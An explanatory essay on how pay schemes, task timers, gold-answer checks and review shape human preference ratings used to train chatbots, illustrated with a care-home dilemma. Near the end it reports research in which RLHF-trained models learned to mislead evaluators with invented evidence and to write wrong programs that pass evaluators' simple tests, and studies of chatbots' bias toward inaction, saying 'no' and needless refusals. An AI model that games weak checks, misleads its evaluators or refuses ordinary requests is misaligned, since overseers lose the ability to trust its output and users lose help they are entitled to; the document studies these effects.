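Objections seldom reached the people who could change those guidelines. Platform workers had no way to send feedback to clients. At the Argentine company, managers filtered workers' concerns, and clients rarely heard them. The company wrote some instructions with its largest client, which gave information a way to reach that client, but managers and team leaders did the writing. It also recorded changes to the instructions, partly to prove to a dissatisfied client that it had done what the client asked.

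According to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), when raters in an ordinary labeling project don't agree often enough, the team either retrains them or, preferably, improves the guidelines. Improving the guidelines is fairer to raters who were confused, and it lets the team learn from someone like Gonzalo. But a team that only wants more agreement can get it by writing down the client's existing answer more clearly.

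### Is the client entitled to set the standard?

A developer could defend all this by arguing that it has to answer for what its chatbot tells people, so it needs the power to make raters apply its policy. After the Reuters report, for example, US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the standards and for written answers by a set date, and it would have made no sense to ask its raters instead.

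Clients also pay for consistency. The founder of the Sofia company told Miceli and colleagues that labeling problems usually came from different interpretations of the task, and seldom from laziness. Some inconsistencies are dangerous. A worker in *The Data-Production Dispositif* recalled learning in training that a self-driving car could crash if she labeled a police car as an ordinary one. Many raters at both companies Miceli and colleagues visited also found their work easier when the client gave clear instructions. And a client that orders prescriptive labeling, in which raters apply a rule and set aside their own views, hasn't promised that the labels will reflect the raters' opinions.

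This defense works well for explicit policy. If Meta bans a certain kind of medical advice, a reviewer who corrects a rater for approving it is doing an ordinary job. People can then blame Meta for the policy, if they can find out what it is. Willison called documents like Meta's some of the best available evidence of how we can expect these systems to behave, and wished AI companies were more open about such decisions. The defense is much weaker for a rule like Surge's website list, because Anthropic can't have exercised a right to set a standard it didn't know about.

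The client's decision also isn't necessarily neutral just because the client has the right to make it. The Decoder (2025) reports that, around the time of the leak, Meta hired a right-wing activist to address complaints about "woke AI". Raters who apply a company's standards will also apply any changes it makes to them for political reasons.

The defense fails when someone collects labels under a rule and later presents them as people's preferences or values. *The Data-Production Dispositif* quotes one set of instructions that began, "We value your individual opinion", and ended with a warning that judges who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". If the client decides which opinions are low quality, raters have reason to give the opinion they think the client wants. Similarly, Google described raters' work to the Guardian as "external feedback on our products", but by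 the worker's account, the raters were following guidelines and settling their differences in meetings. Google added that the ratings are one of many sources it combines to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models, so any influence on Gemini would be indirect.

The Polish project *PLLuM* shows how easily the two kinds of data mix. It calls its collection a preference dataset, but raters received training materials based on national AI ethics guidelines and could refer prompts they were unsure about to an ethics coordinator. Senior reviewers also spot-checked the ratings, focusing on unexpected patterns and extreme values. These practices are reasonable for a team that wants its model to follow a code of ethics. But an honest dissenter's ratings are likely to look unexpected or extreme, so the spot checks would pick out dissenters more often than a random audit would. Anyone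 who used the finished data to learn what Polish speakers prefer would partly be learning what the guidelines recommend.

Miceli and colleagues propose that datasets document, among other things, who resolved disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. For a preference dataset, a developer would also need the labels from before and after review. If reviewers had changed 20 percent of the labels on moral questions to match a rulebook, for example, the developer could use the final labels to teach a model its policy, but would need the original labels to find out what the raters preferred.

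## Pay, task timers and the incentive to guess the expected answer

Comparing labels from before and after review can show what raters preferred only if they first gave their own views, and pay gives them a reason not to. A rater who prefers Answer A on the care-home question but suspects the client wants Answer B can protect future income by choosing B. The vendor's records will then show agreement, and filters and reviewers will find no dissent to remove.

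### How vendors pay for a judgment

Vendors pay by the task or by the hour, and with hourly pay they sometimes cap the time they will pay for on each task. Suppose a vendor expects the care-home comparison to take ten minutes and offers either $3 for it or $18 an hour. With these invented figures, a rater who takes 15 minutes would earn:

| Pay scheme | Pay for 10 minutes | Pay for 15 minutes | Hourly rate at 15 minutes |
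|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per task | $3.00 | $3.00 | $12 |
| $18 an hour, no cap | $3.00 | $4.50 | $18 |
| $18 an hour, nothing after 10 minutes | $3.00 | $3.00 | $12 |
| $18 an hour, half rate after 10 minutes | $3.00 | $3.75 | $15 |
| $18 an hour, task expires after 12 minutes | $3.00 | $0 | $0 |

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes American workers' accounts of some of the harsher pay schemes. A rater at the vendor Telus, who checked whether YouTube videos broke the rules, said that someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five. A former Outlier worker described projects on which raters were paid nothing when a task expired after an hour. On another project, the same worker had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving, and earned nothing if the attempt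 failed.

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay when no tasks were available. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to about $13.60 an hour. More than half got no pay for taking qualification tests, and about a quarter got none for training. Vendors had suspended 31 percent of respondents at some point, usually without pay.

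The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The reported wages are also well below those DataAnnotation.tech advertised in 2026. The survey is better evidence that these pay schemes exist than of how common they are.

Google's raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 for the more qualified "super raters", according to the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces. One rater had 30 minutes per task when she joined. Six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes longer. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Leaders then hounded her for spending an hour on a task, and a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". If, as Google says, the ratings don't directly affect its models,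 a shorter timer would mainly affect Google's assessment of how well Gemini works.

Raters complained about timers before Gemini existed. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had rated for Google for ten years, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work could make Google's chatbot Bard dangerous. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. A Bloomberg investigation published in Fortune (2023) found deadlines as short as three minutes in internal documents. According to NPR's *Google’s ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023), Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour, and Appen limited raters to 29 hours a week, which left them without health insurance or sick leave. Google told NPR that its suppliers managed all terms of employment.

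### Skipping a question

Raters can sometimes skip a task if they have too little time or would rather not give an answer they disagree with. Among the surveyed workers, 69 percent had to meet an average estimated time for their tasks, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

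Skipping can also remove disagreement. In the earlier example with 100 raters, 60 careful raters agreed with the client's answer to the care-home question and 15 honestly disagreed. If the 15 dissenters skipped half of such questions and the other 60 skipped a tenth, the dissenters' share of the answers from these 75 raters would fall from 20 to about 12 percent. The client would see fewer answers but might not know who had skipped.

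Vendors and clients restrict skipping, though. Stackhouse said an automated system locked out raters who were too slow or released too many tasks. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The note records that the rater was unsure, but it is meant for gaps in knowledge, so a rater who understands the care-home question and disagrees with the rule still has to choose an answer.

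### What an honest answer costs

A simple calculation shows how much a dissenting rater might lose. Suppose that 10 percent of tasks are hidden test questions, a miss adds 2 percentage points to the rater's risk of removal, and the rater expects to earn $1,000 from future work on the project. These figures are invented, since vendors don't publish real ones. If the rater is certain that the gold answer is B, choosing A has an expected cost of

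0.10 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $2

The task pays $3. A rater who honestly dissents will probably lose nothing on any one task, but over many tasks will lose an average of two-thirds of the pay for each contested item.

The rater usually has to guess the gold answer. Let g be the rater's estimate of the probability that it is B. Choosing A produces a miss with probability g, and choosing B produces one with probability 1 − g, if the item is a test question. The extra cost of choosing A is therefore

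t × r × V × (2g − 1)

where t is the chance that the item is a test question, r is the added risk of removal after a miss, and V is the value of future work. With the figures above, the cost is nothing if g is 50 percent, 80 cents if g is 70 percent and $1.60 if g is 90 percent.

The formula has no term for which answer the rater thinks is better. A rater who cares only about money will choose B whenever B seems more likely to be the gold answer, even if they are sure that A is right. Most people care about other things too, and Stackhouse said that most raters "just rate as accurately as possible" in the time they have. A rater may be willing to lose 80 cents to answer honestly, but the same rater may stop answering honestly if it would lose them $2, or after the fiftieth contested item.

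Explaining the dissent costs the rater more. If the $3 task takes ten minutes, the rater is earning $18 an hour, so five unpaid minutes spent justifying Answer A cost $1.50. With the $2 risk, the total is $3.50, more than the task pays. A good justification might persuade the vendor to forgive the miss. If it halved the added risk of removal, it would save the rater $1, less than the $1.50 it cost to write. With hourly pay and no cap, the rater would lose nothing by writing the explanation and would keep the $1 benefit. A client that wants reasons for unusual answers should pay for the time it takes to write them.

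Higher wages wouldn't necessarily encourage honesty, because raters would have more to lose. If a vendor doubled its rates and a rater expected to earn $2,000 from future work, the cost of dissent would double to $4. On a short project, a rater who expects to earn only $50 more risks 10 cents by choosing A. Raters who can't afford to lose the work have the strongest reason to hide their disagreement. In the survey, 45 percent of workers had no other job, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A client could therefore recruit people with very different incomes and still hear dissent mostly from the better off.

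Raters rarely know the real values of t and r. Only 14 percent of respondents in the survey said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. One GlobalLogic worker said raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the responses they saw. If four of 100 test questions were contested, an honest dissenter who missed only those four would score 96 percent and fall short. A former Outlier worker said the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". When the worker received low marks, managers often suggested raising the average with more good work instead of appealing.

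If a vendor kept contested items out of its test questions and convinced raters of this, t would be zero for the care-home question and raters would expect no penalty for dissenting. If the vendor excluded the items without telling raters, dissenters would be protected from removal but might still choose B out of caution.

### Paying people to match one another

A vendor that has no gold answer can pay raters for matching other raters. The best-studied example is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004 to get people to label images for free. Two strangers who can't communicate see the same picture and type words that describe it. The first word they both type becomes the label, and both score points. By July 2008, at least 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels.

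The game gives players a reason to choose obvious words. Someone who recognizes the dog in a picture as a borzoi should still type "dog" first, because a stranger is more likely to type it. Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, proved a general version of this. In their model, each player makes two choices:

1. How much effort to make. With low effort, a player thinks only of the most common words that fit the picture. With high effort, the player draws on all the relevant words.
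2. In what order to type the words.

If every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, there is an equilibrium in which both make little effort and type their most common words first, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. As long as both start with common words, low effort is a player's best choice even if the other player makes a high effort.

The result changes if the points lead players to care more about matching on rare words than about speed. Typing the rarest words first then becomes an equilibrium. Jain and Parkes also show that high effort can be an equilibrium if word frequencies resemble those of English and the points rise suitably with each rarer word.

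People who played the game behaved much as the first model predicts. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic studied Google's version, which gave each picture a list of taboo words that earlier players had matched on. They built a program that guessed the next label from the taboo words, without seeing the picture. Jain and Parkes report that it agreed with a human player 81 percent of the time on pictures with at least one taboo word. Google had awarded more points for descriptive words, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small.

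Suppose a vendor pays a 50-cent bonus when two raters agree on the care-home question, and a dissenter who favors A expects 70 percent of colleagues to choose B. Choosing B earns the bonus 70 percent of the time and choosing A earns it 30 percent of the time, so an honest answer costs the dissenter 20 cents on average. That cost rises as other dissenters make the same calculation and switch to B, and it reaches 50 cents when no one else chooses A.

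Everyone choosing A would be just as stable, because the bonus rewards agreement on either answer. Raters need a way to predict which answer their colleagues will choose, and they can use the rulebook and the feedback on earlier test questions. The bonus could therefore move raters toward the client's view even if nobody checked their answers against it.

The comparison with the ESP game is imperfect because a player who types "dog" gives a true but vague label, while a dissenter who chooses B reports a preference they don't have. Raters also don't always know how many colleagues disagree with them. Vendors don't have to reward the majority answer, either. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that removes the advantage of siding with the majority.

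### What experiments on pay have found

Experiments show that bonuses and higher pay can improve people's work, but mainly on tasks that people do better when they try harder. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 typos added. They randomly assigned the workers to six groups. Two groups got no bonus, two got $1 regardless of how well they did, and two got $1 if they found 75 percent of the typos that other workers had found. The researchers also guaranteed workers in one group of each pair the basic 50 cents if they found at least one typo.

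| Change in pay | Effect on the average number of typos found |
|---|---|
| Adding a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos | 1.3 more |
| Adding a $1 bonus for everyone | 1.3 more |
| Guaranteeing the basic pay, with no bonus | 1.5 fewer |
| Guaranteeing the basic pay, with a bonus for everyone | 1.3 fewer |

Workers without the guarantee found more typos than those with it, even though no one had told them about a minimum standard. On MTurk, a client can reject a person's work, which means no pay and a lower approval rating. Ho and colleagues think these workers assumed their work might be rejected and tried to avoid that. Raters may likewise assume that dissent is risky, even if the vendor has never said so.

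Ho and colleagues turned this into a model. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting paid. In the care-home case, the choice between A and B replaces quality, and the rater's belief about the gold answer determines both probabilities. In the model, c(q) can be negative if people enjoy the work, so it could also include the satisfaction of giving an honest answer.

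The bonus for finding 75 percent of the typos rewarded agreement, since the researchers told workers they would compare their results with other people's. It improved the work because the other workers had mostly found real typos. It also cost less, averaging 97 cents per worker in total, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the bonus. Vendors therefore have a good financial reason to make some pay conditional on results. But on a contested moral question, the same scheme would reward people for working out what others think, without anything like real typos to keep the group accurate.

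Very small bonuses seem to have little effect. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who compared 14 incentive schemes. Four of them tied 3 cents to performance, on top of 30 cents in basic pay. Of those four, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others made a statistically significant difference, and one significant result in a comparison of so many schemes could be luck. In Ho and colleagues' own tests, which offered between 5 cents and $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found.

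Mason and Watts (2009), by contrast, found that raising basic pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The workers either put images in order or found words in a jumble of letters. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay didn't motivate them further. A quota system produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier experiments already knew what they had to do, because the tasks were easy or came with extra instructions. Their own proofreaders were unsure what was expected, so higher pay gave them more reason to make sure the client accepted their work. If that explanation is right, a vendor that pays well but has vague standards would get especially cautious raters.

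Bonuses also failed when workers had to transcribe handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents, though they helped when workers had to find differences between pictures. In the first two experiments, workers who spent more time did better. For example, each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found. On the transcription tasks, time and quality had no significant relationship, perhaps because the handwriting was too easy and the recordings were too hard. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve quality only if more effort produces better work.

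On the care-home question, a rater who disagrees with the gold answer is more likely to match it after thinking longer about what the client expects, but not after thinking longer about the parent's interests. A bonus for accuracy could therefore encourage raters to study the rulebook and remember past corrections. This effort is useful if the client wants raters to apply its rule, but it makes the data worse if the client wants their own views.

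No experiment described here directly tested whether paying raters to match an expected answer moves them away from their own view. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* warns that studies of how pay affects quality depend on objective criteria for good work, which social scientists often lack. A better test for moral judgments would be to ask raters privately for their own view, then pay a random half of them a flat rate and the other half for matching a hidden gold answer. If the second group's paid answers differed more from their private ones than the first group's did, the incentive would be the likely cause.

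### Moral judgment under time pressure

Timers might also change what raters believe, apart from any wish to please the client. According to the best-known theory, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people have a quick emotional reaction against harming someone and need slower reasoning to overcome it and accept the harm for a better outcome. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

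Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this with 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read ten dilemmas, such as whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat, and said whether the action was morally right. Half had to answer within eight seconds of reading, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering.

In dilemmas that involved harming someone by force as a means to an end, the hurried students answered "no" 52 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those who waited. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other dilemmas. In a second experiment with 80 students, the researchers set no time limit but told half of them to answer quickly and half to deliberate. On the same kind of dilemma, those told to answer quickly said "no" 50 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those told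 to deliberate.

The students may have said "no" quickly because it was the easier answer to a hard question, rather than because they felt strongly about the harm. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also found that a time limit made people less willing to accept harm for a better outcome. They pointed out that "no" meant both doing nothing and obeying a moral rule, so the experiments couldn't easily show which of the two people were choosing.

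Larger and later studies make the effect look doubtful. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some answered four dilemmas under time pressure or after a delay, and others answered with or without a distracting mental task. Neither time pressure nor distraction affected their moral judgments.

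Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Among 119 Japanese women students, 52.9 percent favored sacrificing one person to save several when they answered intuitively, 43.7 percent when they deliberated, and 37.0 percent after a group discussion. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024), 25 people had eight seconds to read and answer each dilemma, and 28 others had no time limit. The type of choice did not differ between the groups, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

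These experiments give little reason to think that a shorter timer pushes raters toward one moral theory. They also differ from rating work. Suter and Hertwig's hurried students answered in less than three seconds on average, while the shortest deadlines for Google's raters were a few minutes. The students judged an action, whereas raters judge what a chatbot tells someone about an action, often with a rulebook to consult. The students also didn't risk losing income if they gave an unexpected answer.

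A task timer probably affects ratings mainly by limiting what raters can read and check. Reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. If checking the facts takes another eight, a rater with 30 minutes has 18 left to weigh the moral question and explain a choice, while a rater with 15 minutes has three. A rater with five minutes has one left after reading and would have to skip most of the checking.

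That time matters more to a rater who disagrees with the rule than to one who agrees. A rater may only need to recognize a familiar instruction to choose B on the care-home question. One who prefers A has to work out whether the rule covers this case and, if the project requires it, write a reason that a reviewer will accept. A shorter timer could therefore reduce recorded dissent without changing anyone's moral opinions.

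## Whether raters come to favor safe, hedged and easily checked answers

If raters choose answers partly to get their work accepted, the usual suspicion is that they come to favor answers that are safe, hedged and easy to check. These are three separate claims. The safest response to the care-home question would be to refuse to discuss it. Answer B is hedged but isn't a refusal, since it tells the user what to consider. An answer that listed local care homes and their fees would be easy to check, but it could also take a firm position on the parent's wishes.

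### Safe answers and needless refusals

A rater can make two mistakes about safety: approving a harmful answer, or preferring a needless refusal to a harmless answer. Suppose the rater thinks there is a probability p that a reviewer will consider an answer harmful. If approving a harmful answer costs the rater H and rejecting a harmless one costs R, it pays to be cautious when

p × H > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + H)

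If the penalties for missing a harmful answer and for rejecting a harmless one are equal, the rater should reject an answer only when the reviewer is more likely than not to call it harmful. If the penalty for missing a harmful answer is five times as large, a 17 percent chance is enough. The claim that raters come to favor safe answers therefore depends on the ratio of the two penalties, which vendors don't publish, though clients' forms and instructions give some idea of it.

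The InstructGPT rating form had eight yes/no fields below the overall score. Five covered sexual content, violent content, encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected class, and harmful advice. Two others were for answers that failed to follow the instruction or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, and the last was "Expresses moral judgment".

On the care-home question, a rater would probably tick "Yes" in that field for Answer A and "No" for Answer B. Since the other seven fields all describe possible problems, raters could easily infer that a moral judgment is a problem too, but the label doesn't describe it as one. A "Yes" also had no direct effect on the model, because OpenAI trained its reward model on the rankings. A rater who treated a "Yes" as a fault would have had a reason to mark down preachy refusals as well as opinions, because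 a refusal that scolds the user also expresses a moral judgment.

Raters could also record needless refusals on the form, because an answer that refuses a reasonable request fails to follow the instruction. OpenAI worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocuous ones. Even in the final evaluations, where harmlessness and truthfulness came first, OpenAI told raters to prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less harmless or truthful. This did not apply in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical or legal advice, and a rater could reasonably decide that the care-home question fell into one of those areas.

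Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used a list of ten faults that includes both refusing a reasonable request and giving opinions or otherwise acting like a person. A rater applying this list would mark down Answer A for its opinion and would also mark down a flat refusal, but could find neither fault in Answer B. Rules against preaching and over-refusal therefore don't necessarily help the dissenter, because they can leave the informative but neutral answer as the only one without a fault.

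Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers look for these faults in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Another group scored the same texts for quality by their own standards. Refusals lowered the quality score more than any other fault. But the tasks were to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and fewer than 1 percent of the texts were harmful, so the experiment can't show whether people mark down harmful texts more than refusals.

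### What people chose in seven datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns in seven sets of preference comparisons, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They first turned each answer into a string of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a small neural network to describe the differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair, and had a language model put each feature into words. Last, they estimated how each feature relates to an answer's chance of winning:

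P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

σ is the same function that turns reward scores into probabilities. Length has its own term, so a feature can't look popular merely because longer answers have more of it. For each feature, the table gives the average change in an answer's win rate when the feature is present.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
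|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 |
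| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |

HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's early project, in which raters often disagreed with the company's researchers. LMArena is a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and the Reddit data comes from users' reactions to one another's posts. Anthropic's paid raters preferred refusals to violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's users voted heavily against refusals, often in favor of toxic content.

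Paid work might produce this difference by making people cautious, but there are other explanations. Anthropic was collecting data to make a model harmless, whereas visitors to LMArena want what they have just asked for. The prompts and models differed too. Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

Anthropic's raters also did not favor refusals in general. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined the same data and found that refusal did little to distinguish the answers raters chose from those they rejected. The two findings are consistent if raters preferred refusals of dangerous requests but not of ordinary ones, because these preferences would roughly cancel out.

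*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters also often disagree about refusals, whether the stated reason is safety or the model's limited abilities, and even about which of two refusals is better. A filter that drops items with low agreement, like the one NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2, would probably remove many of these comparisons, making raters appear to agree about refusals more than they did.

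### Doubt about facts and neutrality on moral questions

Raters may come to prefer hedged answers because an answer that claims less gives a reviewer less to object to, which makes it a safer choice for the rater. On factual questions, however, the evidence suggests the opposite.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in four datasets used to train a public reward model. These appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts that expressed uncertainty won 9 percent less often than plain statements. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its title, so some of this bias may not have come from human raters.

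The reward model had a much stronger bias than the data. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. If the scores work like InstructGPT's, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings corresponds to a predicted probability above 99 percent that people will prefer the plain one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes more generally how preference models pick up modest imbalances in the answers people chose and magnify them.

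Newer reward models are also biased against uncertain answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every model tested preferred a direct wrong answer to an uncertain wrong one. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Confident wording also makes mistakes harder for people to notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though better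 answers may simply sound more assertive.

Client instructions can encourage the same preference. OpenAI told its raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear". Raters have reason to avoid a vague answer when the reviewer can look up the facts.

But doubt about a fact is different from neutrality on a moral question. Answer B could list the parent's safety, the parent's independence and the strain on the family without using a word like "perhaps". Answer A could say, "I'm not certain, but maybe you should respect your mother's wishes." Zhou and colleagues' word count would mark A as uncertain and B as plain, even though only A takes a position. Their result therefore doesn't show which answer a rater would prefer.

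Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM, where people talked with models about values and controversial topics, raters preferred answers with a neutral tone. They liked answers less when they gave a definitive opinion, and less still when they openly declined to give one. On abortion, answers with substantive information had an 11-point advantage. These raters would probably favor an Answer B that explains each consideration, but they might prefer Answer A to one that says it depends and recommends a professional.

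Even this preference for informed neutrality isn't universal. People in Community Alignment, which used the same instructions as PRISM, showed almost no preference for answers that depended on the user's circumstances. Reddit users liked definitive answers. Someone in PRISM who preferred neutrality may sincerely have believed that a chatbot shouldn't tell people what to think about abortion. The data doesn't show whether the preference came from that belief or from the wish to please a client.

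Raters may also want to withhold judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced choice can hide a rater's uncertainty, and recommends an "unsure" option that carries no penalty. OpenAI encouraged its raters to rank answers of similar quality as tied, but dropped the ties before training the reward model. A rater who found both care-home answers defensible could have ranked them as tied, but that would not have affected the reward model.

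### What a rater can check and defend

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed much more on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it contained a factual error. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors on Gwet's AC1, which allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance, but checking a fact takes effort. Factual errors also lowered quality scores much less than refusals did.

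Suppose a rater has to defend a preference for Answer A to a reviewer. If the rater writes "The user asked for a yes or no, and B doesn't give one", the reviewer can confirm it in seconds. Checking "B gets the rules on care-home funding wrong" might take a few minutes and a reliable website. But the reviewer can understand "Someone facing this decision deserves a straight answer" at once and still disagree, and the rater can't point to anything on the page that would settle the matter.

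A rater with a moral reason for choosing A might therefore look for a missing heading or a wrong date in B. If the rater would have chosen A anyway, this does no harm to a reward model, which is not trained on the explanation. But if B is tidier and the rater switches to it because that choice is easier to justify, the reward model learns from a formatting preference instead of the rater's moral preference.

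Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed what can happen when a model learns to satisfy the checks people find easy. They trained models to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and to write programs. Then 35 people from Upwork had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

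| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from LMArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. Their wrong answers were more convincing because they contained invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. In a pilot study, the students had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple checks, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that were wrong and hard to read but passed the students' tests.

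The time limits alone didn't cause this result, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Wen and colleagues also never varied the limits, so their experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit weak checking, but not how much a short limit weakens that checking. The questions weren't moral ones, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists time pressure as one reason raters fall back on superficial features, but doesn't test this by varying the time limit.

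Wen and colleagues' payments reveal something about raters' own caution. A student who judged a program earned:

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% ("unsure") | $2 | $2 |

The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure", which never paid more than a guess at 75 percent confidence. Students with more than a one-in-six chance of being right would earn more on average by claiming full confidence. At even odds, the average was $5 for claiming 100 percent and $3 for claiming 75. Yet when the students mistook the trained model's wrong programs for correct ones, they mostly claimed 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because the students knew the problems were hard. Since students often didn't overstate their confidence even when it would have earned them more, incentives alone are a poor guide to what raters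 will do.

The evidence on length and formatting is also mixed. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points on LMArena even with length held constant, the largest positive effect in the table above. But those voters had no reviewer to satisfy, so people evidently like formatted answers even without pressure from a vendor. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that chosen answers in Anthropic's data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length couldn't reliably separate the two. OpenAI instructed raters that a helpful answer shouldn't ramble.

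### Models that prefer doing nothing

If raters have taught models to be cautious about moral questions, the models' advice should show it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction, a kind of caution, more strongly than people did.

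The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

A model with both biases would advise against moving a reluctant parent into a care home. If the move was already booked, it would also advise against canceling it. The parent would stay at home in the first case and go into care in the second only because of the wording. The model gives a definite answer each time, so it isn't hedging. A preference for inaction is therefore only indirect evidence that raters favor answers like B.

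Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of biases in AI moral advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot was strongly biased toward inaction and toward answering "no". The original version, trained only on text, and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments were not. Maier concluded that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior.

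The comparison suggests that chatbot tuning matters, but the experiment covers only one family of models and doesn't separate the effects of ideal answers, safety examples and preference comparisons, which are all part of tuning. The cause could be a developer's rule instead of a habit that raters picked up. Meta's leaked rulebook, for example, prohibited some kinds of definitive advice. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes chatbots that sometimes declined to judge a dilemma because, "As an AI", they had no moral preferences, then chose an option when the researchers asked again. This stock phrase looks more like the result of a policy than of many raters' separate choices, although raters may have helped to teach it by applying the policy.

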